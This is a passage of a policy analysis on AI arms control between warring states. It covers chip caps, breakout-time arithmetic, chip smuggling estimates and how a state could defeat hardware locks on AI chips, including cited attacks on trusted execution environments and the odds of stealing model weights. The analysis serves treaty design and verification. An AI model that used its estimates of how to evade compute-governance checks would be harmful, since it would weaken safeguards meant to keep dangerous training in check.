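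More capable AI makes it riskier to share records with inspectors. Software that can spot a forbidden run in the records can also work out a laboratory's research schedule from them, and a rival could store today's records for a better system to analyse later. Daley therefore wants "filterability", which means that inspectors should receive only proof of compliance and the inspected state should be able to check what they kept. He regards it as conjecture whether anyone can achieve this against a determined government.

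Under a warning agreement, both sides would also enter a war with larger stocks of chips and stronger models than under a cap, so the warning would come when they were closer to the end of the AI race.

### The case against any deal

In their NIPP article *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject both warning agreements and caps. They call it a category error to count and cap AI like a class of weapons. They also argue that a treaty would bind the United States and give China an advantage, because American courts and agencies would make American companies obey it, while China's ruling party stands above the law and can decide that Chinese companies need not.

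Dodge and Hochberg point to China's record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations. They also cite Germany, which violated the limits in the Treaty of Versailles while the other parties knew but lacked the will to stop it. They say the Soviet Union had an extremely poor compliance record too. Its biological weapons programme is probably the best example. The Soviet Union signed the convention banning such weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its programme, employing tens of thousands of people. Dodge and Hochberg add that the honest party to a treaty stops learning about the forbidden weapon while the cheat keeps learning.

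The trade record is the weakest part of this evidence, since a government may cheat on market access and still keep a military agreement that protects it. The Soviet case is stronger, but it is mainly evidence against agreements that rely on promises, since the biological weapons convention had no inspectors. If China will cheat whenever it can, that is also a reason to prefer a safeguard that works even when a government tries to cheat.

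Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China chips, chip-making tools and skilled people, and to develop AI as fast as possible itself. This would restrict a wartime enemy without its consent but leave the United States unrestricted. Western control of these supplies also has a half-life of five to ten years, according to estimates they cite. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, would instead use similar pressure to get a mutual deal. They expect China to refuse any slowdown that leaves it permanently second, so they want Washington to be ready to throttle Chinese AI development if a deal requires it.

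In *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner makes a different argument, which does not depend on China being unusually dishonest. If a lead of a few months could be decisive, each side would be tempted to break out and would fear that the other was about to. He contrasts this with the nuclear cuts at the end of the Cold War, which left both sides with thousands of warheads. A state that secretly built 50 more would have gained almost nothing, but it would have gained a monopoly if neither side had any.

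### The race to rearm

The economist Thomas Schelling examined this problem for nuclear weapons in *The Role of Deterrence in Total Disarmament* (1962). He argued that disarmament cannot remove the knowledge of how to make weapons, so countries that began a war without them would build them as they fought. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he argued that governments in such a world would keep plans to rebuild their arsenals within weeks and lists of enemy facilities to destroy first. Any crisis could start a race to rebuild, and the first country to finish a few bombs could use them to stop the others.

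By the same logic, a cap on AI would not end competition in wartime. Each government would prepare to seize chips, conscript engineers and bomb the other's data centres, and whichever had prepared best might win.

The writer Jonathan Schell drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. In *The Abolition* (1984), he proposed that states abolish their nuclear weapons but keep the ability to rebuild them. Under this "weaponless deterrence", as he called it, an aggressor would hold back because it knew its victim could rearm too. Nuclear retaliation would take weeks instead of minutes, giving governments time to discover a mistake, negotiate or rally other countries against the violator. For Schell, the purpose of disarming was to make any race slower and visible to everyone.

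Both arguments depend on how much it matters to finish first. With nuclear weapons, finishing a month later may be good enough if the second country's bomb factories survive that month, because a handful of bombs can devastate a country and so restore deterrence. With AI, finishing second may be much less useful if the first system can rapidly improve itself or disable its rivals. Schell's case is therefore strong if AI progress stays gradual but weak if it suddenly accelerates. Even if it does accelerate, a world without limits is no safer, because a country could gain the same sudden lead there with more chips.

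In 1962, Schelling did not think a disarmed world was hopeless. He thought its designers should try to make the race to rearm less rewarding for the side that started first. This is a reasonable description of the purpose of a strict chip cap or an equal reserve.

### Time to act on a warning

A warning is useful only if the state that receives it has time to act. The 100,000 chips in the hypothetical war could, if unrestrained, complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 12 days. The rival would have those 12 days to notice the run, decide that it was dangerous and destroy the chips, and if it chose to race instead, it would already be behind.

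Military defences take far longer to change. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), the United States began building its first Columbia-class submarine, designed to carry nuclear missiles, in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031. In *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) imagine that AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. That research would have made a century's worth of progress by 2040, before the last of the twelve submarines had first deployed. A warning that a rival had started such research would not speed up submarine construction.

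MIRI accepts that states will want to stop each other, but would draw the red line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them, so that a rival has more time to respond. MAIM also depends on data centres being few, visible and within reach of an attack, and the MAIM paper asks governments to keep them that way. If the owners dispersed or buried their chips, a rival would have little it could hit, even with an early warning.

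## How long a breakout would take

People who favour physical barriers and people who would rely on warning and retaliation disagree first about how long a breakout would take. If a state at war could train a forbidden model within weeks, whatever the treaty had taken from it, its enemies would do better to watch it closely and prepare to strike than to rely on barriers. If barriers could delay the state for several years, many wars would end before it had trained the model. The length of the delay depends mostly on whether the state still has its chips and, if it doesn't, whether it still has the factories that make them.

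### The length of a training run

Four numbers determine how long a training run takes:

days = C / (N × r × u × 86,400).

C is the compute needed to train the model, in FLOP. N is the number of chips, r is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is utilisation, the share of that speed the chips reach in practice. There are 86,400 seconds in a day.

An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so even a well-run cluster may reach only 40 percent of that speed. With those values, one chip performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, which gives these times:

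| Chips | 10^24 FLOP (the MIRI draft's ceiling) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (about the largest known runs of 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 145 days |

Scher and colleagues get two years instead of five for the first entry because they assume 50 percent utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast. Their assumptions would divide every time in the table by about two and a half.

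A stock of 100,000 chips is large but not unusual. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, the year it released GPT-4, and 1.7 million two years later, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia now comes close to 100,000 on its own. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it holds 81,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete the larger run in about six months at 40 percent utilisation. Utilisation might be lower, because the software for Chinese chips is buggy and poorly documented, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains. At 25 percent, the run would take more than nine months.

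The biggest American site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger has only 7 percent of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Colossus 2 must therefore have well over a million H100-equivalents, enough to finish the same run in under two weeks.

All these times are for a single run that succeeds on the first attempt. Developers also use chips to test ideas, and some of their runs fail. If the state needed three times as much compute for experiments as for the final run, the total time would rise from 145 days to 580. A state that had already done the experiments in secret, or had stolen the results, would need closer to 145 days.

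### Why the ceiling adds so little

Making the ceiling a hundred times stricter would delay a state with 100,000 unlocked chips by only about a month. Suppose the state wants a model that takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP and can continue training from the largest model the agreement allowed. Under a ceiling of 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the work is already done, which saves 29 days. Under a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, the saving is seven hours.

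Cutting the stock to a tenth, or 10,000 chips, would slow a defector much more, and the run would take almost four years. The number of chips affects how fast a defector can advance from the training ceiling, and with a large stock it advances so quickly that where it starts matters little.

The ceiling's effects before the war could still add months to a breakout. Engineers who have never trained a very large model have not learned how to keep one running, and the weaker models permitted under the ceiling help less with research. But nobody has measured these effects, and they are much less dependable than a shortage of chips.

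### Better algorithms

The compute needed for a given capability also falls over time. The threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues use comes from Ho and colleagues (2024), who compared language models from 2012 to 2023 by how well they predicted text. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of five to 14 months. That interval implies a yearly improvement of 1.8 to 5.3 times. Estimates that Epoch AI and MIRI published in December 2025 vary more, so a tenfold rate is worth trying too.

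If algorithms improve by a factor g each year, breakout time after t years is the original time divided by g^t. To keep it constant, the parties have to reduce the stock by the same factor:

N(t) = N(0) / g^t.

The table applies this to a model that needs 5 × 10^26 FLOP today, starting with 100,000 chips and a breakout time of 145 days.

| Yearly improvement | Breakout time after three years if the stock stays the same | Stock that would keep it at 145 days |
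|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 25 days | 17,000 chips |
| 3 times | 5 days | 3,700 chips |
| 5.3 times | 1 day | 670 chips |
| 10 times | 3.5 hours | 100 chips |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the parties would have to scrap almost half their remaining chips every year to keep the breakout time from shrinking. At the threefold rate, they would have to scrap two-thirds. It's hard to imagine two rivals agreeing to that even once, and they could not agree to it after a war had started.

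The limit on small unmonitored clusters would have to shrink as well. A limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below one within three years. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them.

Progress may also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself reduced the necessary compute by a factor of 7.2. A similar discovery during the war would cut the 145 days to 20, and the enemy might have no warning of it.

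Progress may be slower under a strict stock cap, because researchers test most new ideas by training models. They made the historical gains while the supply of compute was growing very quickly. With few chips, they could run fewer tests, and some methods show their advantage only at a large scale. The historical rate probably overstates how fast progress would be if countries scrapped most of their chips, but it is a reasonable guess if they kept the chips and only promised not to train large models.

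### Starting from an existing model

A state can make a wartime model by training an existing model further on military tasks, which needs far less compute than training one from scratch. The MIRI draft limits such training to 10^23 FLOP. The 100,000 chips would reach that limit in 42 minutes, and sixteen chips outside the monitored sites would reach it in six months.

The starting model can be quite good. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the best open-weight model on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as the leading closed models had six to seven months earlier. A belligerent without its own frontier model would therefore start only slightly behind in one of the fields where AI could matter most to a war.

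It is uncertain how capable fine-tuning (further training) can make such a model. Scher and colleagues regard a major improvement in fine-tuning methods as one of the main threats to their agreement. If fine-tuning could give the model most of a forbidden model's capabilities, the 145-day figure would be far too long.

### Using the models it already has

For the war itself, a state may get more from running the models it has, which a training ceiling does not restrict, than from training a new one. A rough calculation shows the scale. Language models produce text in tokens, or pieces of words, and each token takes about two operations for every weight the model uses. If P is the number of weights in use and s is the number of tokens each copy produces per second, then the number of copies a state can run at once is

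N × r × u / (2 × P × s).

Chips usually have lower utilisation when they generate text than in training. At an assumed utilisation of 10 percent, the 100,000 chips could run about a million copies of a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, with each copy producing 50 tokens a second. The copies could work day and night to look for weaknesses in enemy software, translate intercepted messages or plan supply routes.

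Counting chips in H100-equivalents can also understate this capacity. Epoch AI found that in the year to November 2026, the world's computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6 times, while its capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, grew 4.6 times. A cap defined by arithmetic speed would have missed much of the growth in capacity to run agents.

Some of the copies could work on AI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, was recently doubling about every month. Spending is a poor measure of results, but it suggests that the company finds the agents useful. Scher and colleagues accept that once AI can do a substantial part of AI research, an agreement must control the use of models as well as their training, which would require more invasive checks. Their draft does not attempt to control use.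 In a war of a few months, the million copies would probably matter more than any model the state could finish training.

### Making chips again

A state that has scrapped its chips, or lost them in the first hours of the war, can make more if its factories survive. An advanced chip typically takes three to six months to go from a blank wafer to a tested and packaged processor, though a factory that is already running delivers finished chips every day.

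China is the obvious case, though most comparisons focus on how far behind its chip industry is. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents and Huawei shipped 132,000, according to Voronoi's *Ranked*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, its output would still be less than half of Nvidia's.

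Those comparisons matter in a race where both sides produce at full speed, but after a mass scrapping, the important figure is how many chips the factories can make. At its late-2025 rate, Huawei could replace all 100,000 chips in the example within ten weeks.

Huawei may not be able to keep up that rate. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so Nvidia would produce more than 200 times as much compute. At that ratio, Huawei would produce only about 100,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 if Nvidia's shipments grew as fast as the whole market. Huawei may have made many of its 2025 chips with foreign memory bought before export controls tightened, in which case its output would fall as the stockpile ran out.

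A simple model turns these rates into a breakout time. If the factories deliver m chips a day and each starts work as soon as it arrives, the total compute after t days is half of m × q × t², where q is what one chip does in a day. The state therefore reaches the compute C after

t = √(2C / (m × q)).

For 5 × 10^26 FLOP, this gives about 140 days at Huawei's rate in late 2025 and 325 days at the lower rate. If the factories had been closed, producing the first chips would add three to six months. A state with no chips but intact factories would therefore need between five and 17 months, compared with just under five for the state that kept its 100,000 chips. The model understates the time needed, since engineers cannot add chips to a training run every day and the state also needs somewhere to house them. Even so, scrapping chips while leaving the factories in place would delay a breakout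 by about a year at most, and perhaps hardly at all.

Spare parts could shorten the delay, and an inventory of AI chips would miss a warehouse full of memory and unfinished processors. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring the production of memory and logic chips, as well as their testing, packaging and assembly, and halting production wherever monitoring isn't possible. That should limit new stockpiles, but it would not reveal what companies had bought before the agreement.

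Imports could matter more than either. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that exporting three million Nvidia H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. China has ordered few H200s so far, but a single peacetime licensing decision could outweigh several years of domestic production.

### Building the factories again

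Dismantling the factories would add years. TSMC began building its first factory in Arizona in April 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. Its first factory in Japan, which makes less advanced chips, took under three years. In both cases TSMC had experienced staff, willing suppliers and a government that wanted the project to succeed. A belligerent under blockade would have no foreign help, though it could order people to work around the clock and ignore the cost. The data centre is a smaller obstacle. Epoch AI notes that developers can take the largest ones from empty land to operation in under two years, and a state could build one while it waited for the chips.

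Lithography equipment would be the hardest thing to replace. ASML makes only about 60 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, each costing $200 million to $400 million, and relies on the German company Zeiss for their mirrors. The machines also need specialist maintenance and a steady supply of parts, so a state that owned some could not count on running them for long without ASML's help.

An invader might not be able to use captured machines at all. Bloomberg, citing unnamed people, reported in May 2024 that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in 2022 that an invasion would leave its factories inoperable because they depend on constant contact with foreign suppliers of materials, parts and software.

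Neither company has shown publicly how the remote shutdown works or how long it would last. A machine that ASML has switched off is still intact, and engineers with physical access can try to replace its control system. The shutdown would also stop production for Taiwan's friends. It would help deny an invader immediate use of the factories, but it has no effect on factories that a state already runs on its own territory.

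China's own factories do not use extreme ultraviolet machines. They make Huawei's processors with an older type of lithography that needs more steps to print fine circuits. Epoch AI describes Huawei as stuck at the 5- to 7-nanometre class, a few generations behind the best. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine that produced the right light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

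This makes the MIRI estimate of a decade or more look plausible for a state that has to rebuild the whole supply chain, including the machines that make the factory equipment. That estimate would be too long for a state that had closed its factories but stored the older equipment, which might need only the three to four years it takes to build a new factory, or less if the buildings were still standing.

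### Chips nobody counted

The estimates so far assume that a state has only the chips it declared. Most of these estimates could be irrelevant if the state had hidden enough chips, because it would not have to wait for a factory or recover a data centre abroad.

One of Plan A's authors gives a median estimate that a competently run Chinese project could divert about 0.5 percent of the world's compute, and thinks the figure for an American project would be similar. Converting that share into chips requires a cumulative world total, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. A later Epoch AI estimate implies about 22 million at the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.6 times in a year, it would reach roughly 57 million by the end of 2026. Adding up quarterly sales, which Epoch AI says have been growing about two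 and a half times a year, gives nearly the same answer.

If the total is 55 million H100-equivalents, 0.5 percent is 275,000. That is almost three times the declared stock in the hypothetical war, and it could complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in less than eight weeks. A state that hid that many and scrapped every declared chip would still have more computing power than a state that hid none and kept 100,000.

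Past smuggling suggests that 0.5 percent is plausible. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in breach of American export controls. That was about 3 percent of the world's compute and a third of China's. Epoch AI used indictments and press investigations to add up the chips that went missing on the way out, and separately estimated sales on China's grey market from the number of dealers and the size of their orders. The two results overlapped, but both involve a lot of guesswork. The 90 percent interval for the total runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, because publicly alleged cases account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents and could represent anywhere from 10 to 80 percent of all smuggling.

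Trade statistics support the same conclusion. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

Hiding chips from American customs officers is easier than hiding them from inspectors inside China. The Chinese government probably knows where many of the smuggled chips are, and most may sit in ordinary commercial data centres that it would have to declare. But the smuggling shows that an inventory based on sales records could miss several times as many chips as the Plan A estimate assumes.

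The electricity that chips use makes a large secret stock harder to hide. OpenAI's figures work out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and those for Huawei's Horinger site at about 2.1, so 275,000 H100-equivalents would need roughly 300 to 580 megawatts, which would be conspicuous at a single site. The state could split the chips among 275 sites of 1,000 each, a size that Scher and colleagues are unsure inspectors could find. But training one model across hundreds of sites is slow, and more sites mean more people who might reveal the secret. The state could also leave the chips switched off in a warehouse until the war began, which would hide them better but give its engineers no practice in using them.

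A hidden stock of chips would also age. Epoch AI puts the typical working life of an AI chip at three to six years, although chips in storage might last longer. The stock would therefore be most dangerous if war broke out soon after the signing.

The importance of unmonitored chips also depends on how many chips everyone else has. Plan A describes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents in a world with 200 million, and predicts that the project would advance slowly because its share is so small. In a world that had scrapped its chips, the same project might have more compute than all its rivals together. Scher and colleagues would object to comparing the project with the world total in either case, because they think the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. That seems the better measure for a state at war, since its chips would take the same time to train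 a forbidden model however many its enemies owned. An enemy with far more chips could, however, respond by training a better model.

### Measurements that would narrow the range

Some of these uncertainties are much larger than others. A cluster's actual speed is the easiest to settle, since engineers could time a test run on Chinese hardware, but cautious and optimistic assumptions about it differ by a factor of only about 2.5.

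The size of the secret stock matters more. The upper end of Epoch AI's interval for smuggled chips is more than five times the lower end. Investigators could narrow that range by comparing sales with the chips they find on site. For example, Epoch AI recounts that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found about 86,000 when it catalogued the company's sites. Such a check need not go back far, because chips sold in the last two years make up a large majority of the world's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* recommends requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, which would reveal who was using the chips that are accounted for.

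To estimate how long a state without chips would take to break out, inspectors would need to know how much high-bandwidth memory and how many unfinished processors it held, and how long its lithography machines could run without outside servicing. ASML must have a good idea of how long the machines could run. Counting the memory and processors would require access to warehouses that no proposed chip register covers.

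Algorithmic progress is a larger source of error than any of these. Over three years, the two ends of the interval from Ho and colleagues give breakout times that differ by a factor of 25. The MIRI draft would let inspectors evaluate models from monitored training runs, partly to see how much more capable such models become each year. These evaluations would give early warning of general progress, but they might miss methods that work only at a larger scale or that a government keeps secret.

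The remaining unknown is C, the compute needed for a decisive military capability. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous abilities. With 100,000 chips, training would take three days if the model needed 10^25 FLOP and almost eight years if it needed 10^28. Inspectors cannot find out which figure is right before someone has trained the model.

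## Whether built-in limits would hold against a state that owns the chips

A state with 100,000 ordinary AI chips could train a forbidden model in about 145 days. If FlexHEG locks protect the chips, the state's engineers have to defeat them first. The second dispute between people who favour physical barriers and people who would rely on retaliation is over how much time that adds. A complete FlexHEG device probably does not exist yet, so the evidence comes from processors already on sale and from arithmetic.

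### Why war is the hardest case

Most chip security protects the owner from outsiders, but a built-in limit has to restrain the owner, who can take the chip apart. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) ranks attackers by how much they will spend and how much they mind getting caught. The highest rank is the "openly adversarial" attacker, who spends heavily and does not care who finds out. A state that has gone to war and expelled the inspectors fits that description.

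In peacetime, the need for secrecy limits an attack on the chips. A company evading its own government's rules could involve only a few trusted employees and tamper only with chips it could plausibly report as lost. Petrie and Aarne think a state cheating in secret could use hundreds of specialists, and one cheating openly could use thousands. The state may also have helped design the built-in limits, which would have given it a chance to plant a weakness years earlier. O'Gara and colleagues note that tools for imaging and altering chips are getting cheaper, and that the methods chipmakers use to find manufacturing faults also help attackers.

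Petrie and Aarne conclude that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, but they find it hard to estimate how much effort each device would take. Whether the enclosures are useful depends on that effort. If a team needed a month for each chip, 1,000 teams would take more than eight years to unlock 100,000 chips.

### What researchers have broken

The best recent evidence concerns trusted execution environments, processor features that shield a computation from the rest of the machine. Cloud companies use them to assure customers that nobody running the server can read their data. The processor also signs a statement of what software it is running, a process called attestation.

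In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix defeated the latest trusted execution environments sold by Intel and AMD. They needed physical access to the server and cheap off-the-shelf electronics, according to the trade publication SC Media. The blog Unmitigated Risk puts the cost at about $1,000. A forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, says the attack took about 15 minutes and that a false statement passed Intel's check at the highest level of trust. The cost and time figures are second-hand, but even if they were ten times too low, the attack would be easy for a state.

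Nvidia's protected mode for AI chips relies on attestation from the server's main processor, and SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that their attack also breaks the AI chip's attestation.

Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and SC Media reports the same of AMD. Makers do fix software flaws. That same month, AMD released fixes for one found by researchers at ETH Zurich, according to MiTAC Computing's *Security Center*. AMD sometimes does more than it has promised. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists fixes from December 2025 for a flaw that also required physical access.

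Commercial priorities explain much of this. According to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), chipmakers have favoured protection that barely slows the computer, even if it is less resistant to physical attack. They rely on the cloud company to guard the building, but under an AI agreement, that company or its government might be the one breaking the rules.

The servers had no tamper-responding enclosure, so none of this shows that a FlexHEG enclosure would fail. It does count against Petrie and Aarne's suggestion to verify treaties with trusted execution environments while engineers developed better hardware. They wanted to back up those environments with tamper evidence and intelligence gathering, and after October 2025 verification would have to rely mostly on these backups.

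Nvidia's protections have improved. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found that the H100 left its high-bandwidth memory and the direct links between chips unprotected. By August 2026, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the newer Blackwell chips encrypted those links. These features keep data private, but they do not stop an owner from running other software outside the protected mode.

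Demand for physical protection may be growing. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for AI chips that protect models even under physical attack. But a company that buys such chips wants to protect its models from thieves, and has no reason to pay for limits on its own use of the chips.

The security devices from IBM and Private Machines are closer to what FlexHEG needs. Petrie and Aarne report that nobody has publicly broken the current models, though researchers broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about their defences, and a government that had broken one would be unlikely to announce it.

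### A flaw that frees every chip

An error in the guarantee processor's software, or a gap in the rules it enforces, might let a state unlock all its chips at once. The enclosures would then make no difference, because the state would lose no chips and almost no time. Its breakout would again take about 145 days.

A stolen signing key could have the same effect. In the war between states A and B, where both must sign new firmware, A would only need to steal B's key to write any rules it liked. Adding more approvers would help, as long as all of them had to sign.

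In peacetime, the approvers can fix a software flaw once someone reports it, but a state that discovers one on its own can keep it secret for use in a war. Aarne and Petrie add that this state could also veto any change to the rules, and so remain the only state free of them. They accept that even the possibility of this could make a ruleset-based agreement unacceptable to many important states.

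Engineers can reduce the risk of a flaw in the guarantee processor by keeping it small and proving mathematically that its most important software does what it should. O'Gara and colleagues doubt that anyone could prove this for every component under every kind of attack. Nobody can put a useful number on the remaining risk, so any estimate of breakout time for locked chips holds only if there is no such flaw.

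### Unlocking the chips one by one

If there is no shortcut, engineers have to defeat each enclosure separately. No published figure exists for how long that would take with AI chips, so the inputs here are only illustrative. Suppose each chip takes a crew eight hours, and the state has 1,000 crews working in shifts around the clock. With N chips, h hours per chip and k crews, the unlocking takes

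U = (N × h) / (24 × k) days,

or about 33 days for 100,000 chips.

The enclosures will also destroy some of the chips. If half survive, the training run takes twice as long, 290 days instead of 145. The crews can add chips to the run as they free them, so on average each surviving chip loses only half of the unlocking period. If D is the training time with the full stock and L is the share of chips destroyed, the state finishes after about

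D / (1 − L) + U / 2 days,

as long as the unlocking ends before the training does. Otherwise, the state finishes a little sooner than the formula gives. These are the results for a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP:

| Hours per chip | No chips destroyed | Half destroyed | Nine in ten destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 months | 10 months | 4 years |
| 80 | 10 months | 15 months | Nearly 4½ years |

At eight hours per chip, the labour alone adds only two or three weeks. The loss of chips matters far more, so the best measure of an enclosure is probably how many chips it destroys when experts try to open it.

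Those losses would fall with practice. A state could ruin 1,000 chips while learning, which is 1 percent of its stock and would cost about $30 million at $30,000 a chip. It could do most of that learning before the war. A shortage of equipment would protect the limits more reliably. If unlocking the chips required a rare machine and the state had only 50, the job would take almost two years.

Industry can already rework hardware in bulk. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines that converted gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Those cards had no defences, so the example shows only that the labour and organisation are within reach.

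If each enclosure held a rack of 72 chips, the state would have 1,389 enclosures to open instead of 100,000, and at eight hours each its 1,000 crews would finish within a day. A larger enclosure might take longer to open, and the state would lose 72 chips with each failed attempt. But Petrie and Aarne point out that a larger enclosure also has more surface in which to find a weak spot.

### Copying a model takes fewer chips than training one

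A state may need to compromise only one device to steal a model, since it can then copy the weights freely. But Petrie and Aarne think it might have to modify thousands or even millions of chips to get around a licence.

Suppose only 1 in 100 attacks on an enclosure succeeds and the other 99 destroy the chip. If the state attacked its whole stock, it would end up with 1,000 working chips, which would take 40 years to complete the training run. But if it only wanted a model stored on the chips, 100 attempts would give it a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and 500 would give it more than 99 percent. This assumes each attacked device holds the whole model or the key to it, but a very large model may be spread over several devices.

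The same enclosure could therefore prevent a forbidden training run but fail to protect a model. This matters most when a state may use a model but not copy it, as with one shared by a joint project, or when its army has captured a rival's chips. Once the state has the weights, it can run or retrain the model on any unlocked chips it owns.

### How the designers would raise the cost

Petrie and Aarne want the lock to be hard enough to defeat that most states, in most circumstances, would not find it worth the effort. They do not claim that it has to be unbreakable. They compare this to the Biological Weapons Convention, which they say used inspections to make cheating harder. The comparison is poor because that convention had no inspectors. War increases what a state would gain by defeating the lock, so a lock that is strong enough in peacetime may not be strong enough in wartime.

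To guard against planted weaknesses, Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures, with rival blocs designing and making different layers. A weakness one bloc hid in its layer would not open the others. But a state attacking its own chips would know its bloc's layer thoroughly, so only the rival bloc's layer would slow it down much.

Random inspections before a war would make it harder for a state to practise defeating the chips' limits. Devices could record when they were switched off, and owners would have to explain the gaps. Broken devices would go to a trusted facility for destruction, so that a state could not secretly keep them for experiments. Aarne and Petrie think such checks would be necessary at first even if the chips enforced the rules, because nobody could assume that the enclosure would resist someone with unrestricted access. The checks would end when the war began, but they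 might leave the state's engineers with less experience of breaking into the devices.

If the designs are published, a state could build its own copies of an enclosure and practise attacking them. Aarne and Petrie answer that the main attackers are the states in the agreement, which would know the design anyway. Publishing the designs might also fail to reveal every weakness. Cryptographers have suspected the US National Security Agency of putting subtle weaknesses into two published encryption standards, and Aarne and Petrie think a weakness in a physical defence might be even harder to spot. They suggest that the rivals design the enclosure together and justify each choice.

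O'Gara and colleagues propose using several different designs, so that a method for defeating one would work on only some of the chips. This should help limit training, but it could make stealing a model easier, since a thief could choose the weakest design. They also note that owners replace AI chips every two or three years, so attackers would have to start again if each generation fixed the last one's flaws. A war or a halt in chip production would interrupt that cycle.

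Having chips disable themselves when they detect tampering is the defence best suited to war, because it needs no inspectors. Its weakness is false alarms. Even if each chip had a false alarm only once a century on average, a stock of 100,000 would lose about 1,000 chips a year, worth some $30 million. Owners would press for less sensitive sensors, which attackers could evade more easily.

### Heat, cables and repairs

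Much research on tamper protection concerns smart cards and other small, low-power chips, which need far less cooling than AI chips. A barrier between the chip and its cooling plate would have to be very thin and conduct heat well. A barrier around both the chip and the plate would need openings for air or liquid. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling air openings with metal foam that leaves no straight path to the inside, or keeping the liquid in a closed loop that releases its heat at the wall.

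The cables between chips also make the chips harder to enclose. An H100 can exchange 900 gigabytes a second with neighbouring chips, and engineers pack the chips tightly because longer cables add cost and delay. If each chip has its own enclosure, the cables have to pass through its walls, and the data on them needs encryption. Sealing a whole rack keeps most of the cables inside but makes repairs harder. In Nvidia's racks, every chip connects through central switches, so a spare can take over from a broken one. Google's chips connect in a grid, where a broken chip disrupts the routes between others.

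O'Gara and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet tested existing tamper protections extensively on the high-performance chips used to train AI. They warned that such tests might be difficult without the chip designers' help.

The development plan that Petrie and Aarne outline would not fill this gap either, because it is for an enclosure that is only tamper-evident. They give tamper resistance a lower priority because they expect companies to develop it to protect their models. An enclosure that could resist a state in open breach might need a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to classified research. Their estimate of two to four years until deployment therefore does not apply to the tamper-resistant enclosure that a war would require.

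### A test against expert attackers

A useful test would give a large team of specialists what a state at war would have: the full design, unrestricted access, the best equipment and plenty of chips to ruin while practising. The team would attack a fresh batch of working AI chips in their enclosures. The organisers would record the hours and equipment used per chip, the share of chips destroyed, and whether the remaining chips could still train a model together. Those results would replace the invented numbers in the example.

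A batch of 300 chips, which would cost about $9 million, could be enough. If the team attacked all 300 and freed none, the organisers could be 95 percent confident that its success rate was below about 1 percent, assuming that each attempt was equally likely to succeed. A second team would have to spend months looking for a software flaw that freed every chip, though failing to find one would prove much less.

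Aarne and Petrie would invite intelligence agencies to attack the production process and reward them for success. But if state A's agency found a way to open the enclosures around A's own chips, it would have good reason to keep that secret. State B needs to know whether A's chips will stay locked, so it should run its own test on the same devices. B would have to repeat the test for each new design and assume that A's engineers had been practising for longer.

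## What happened to custody and inspection when war came

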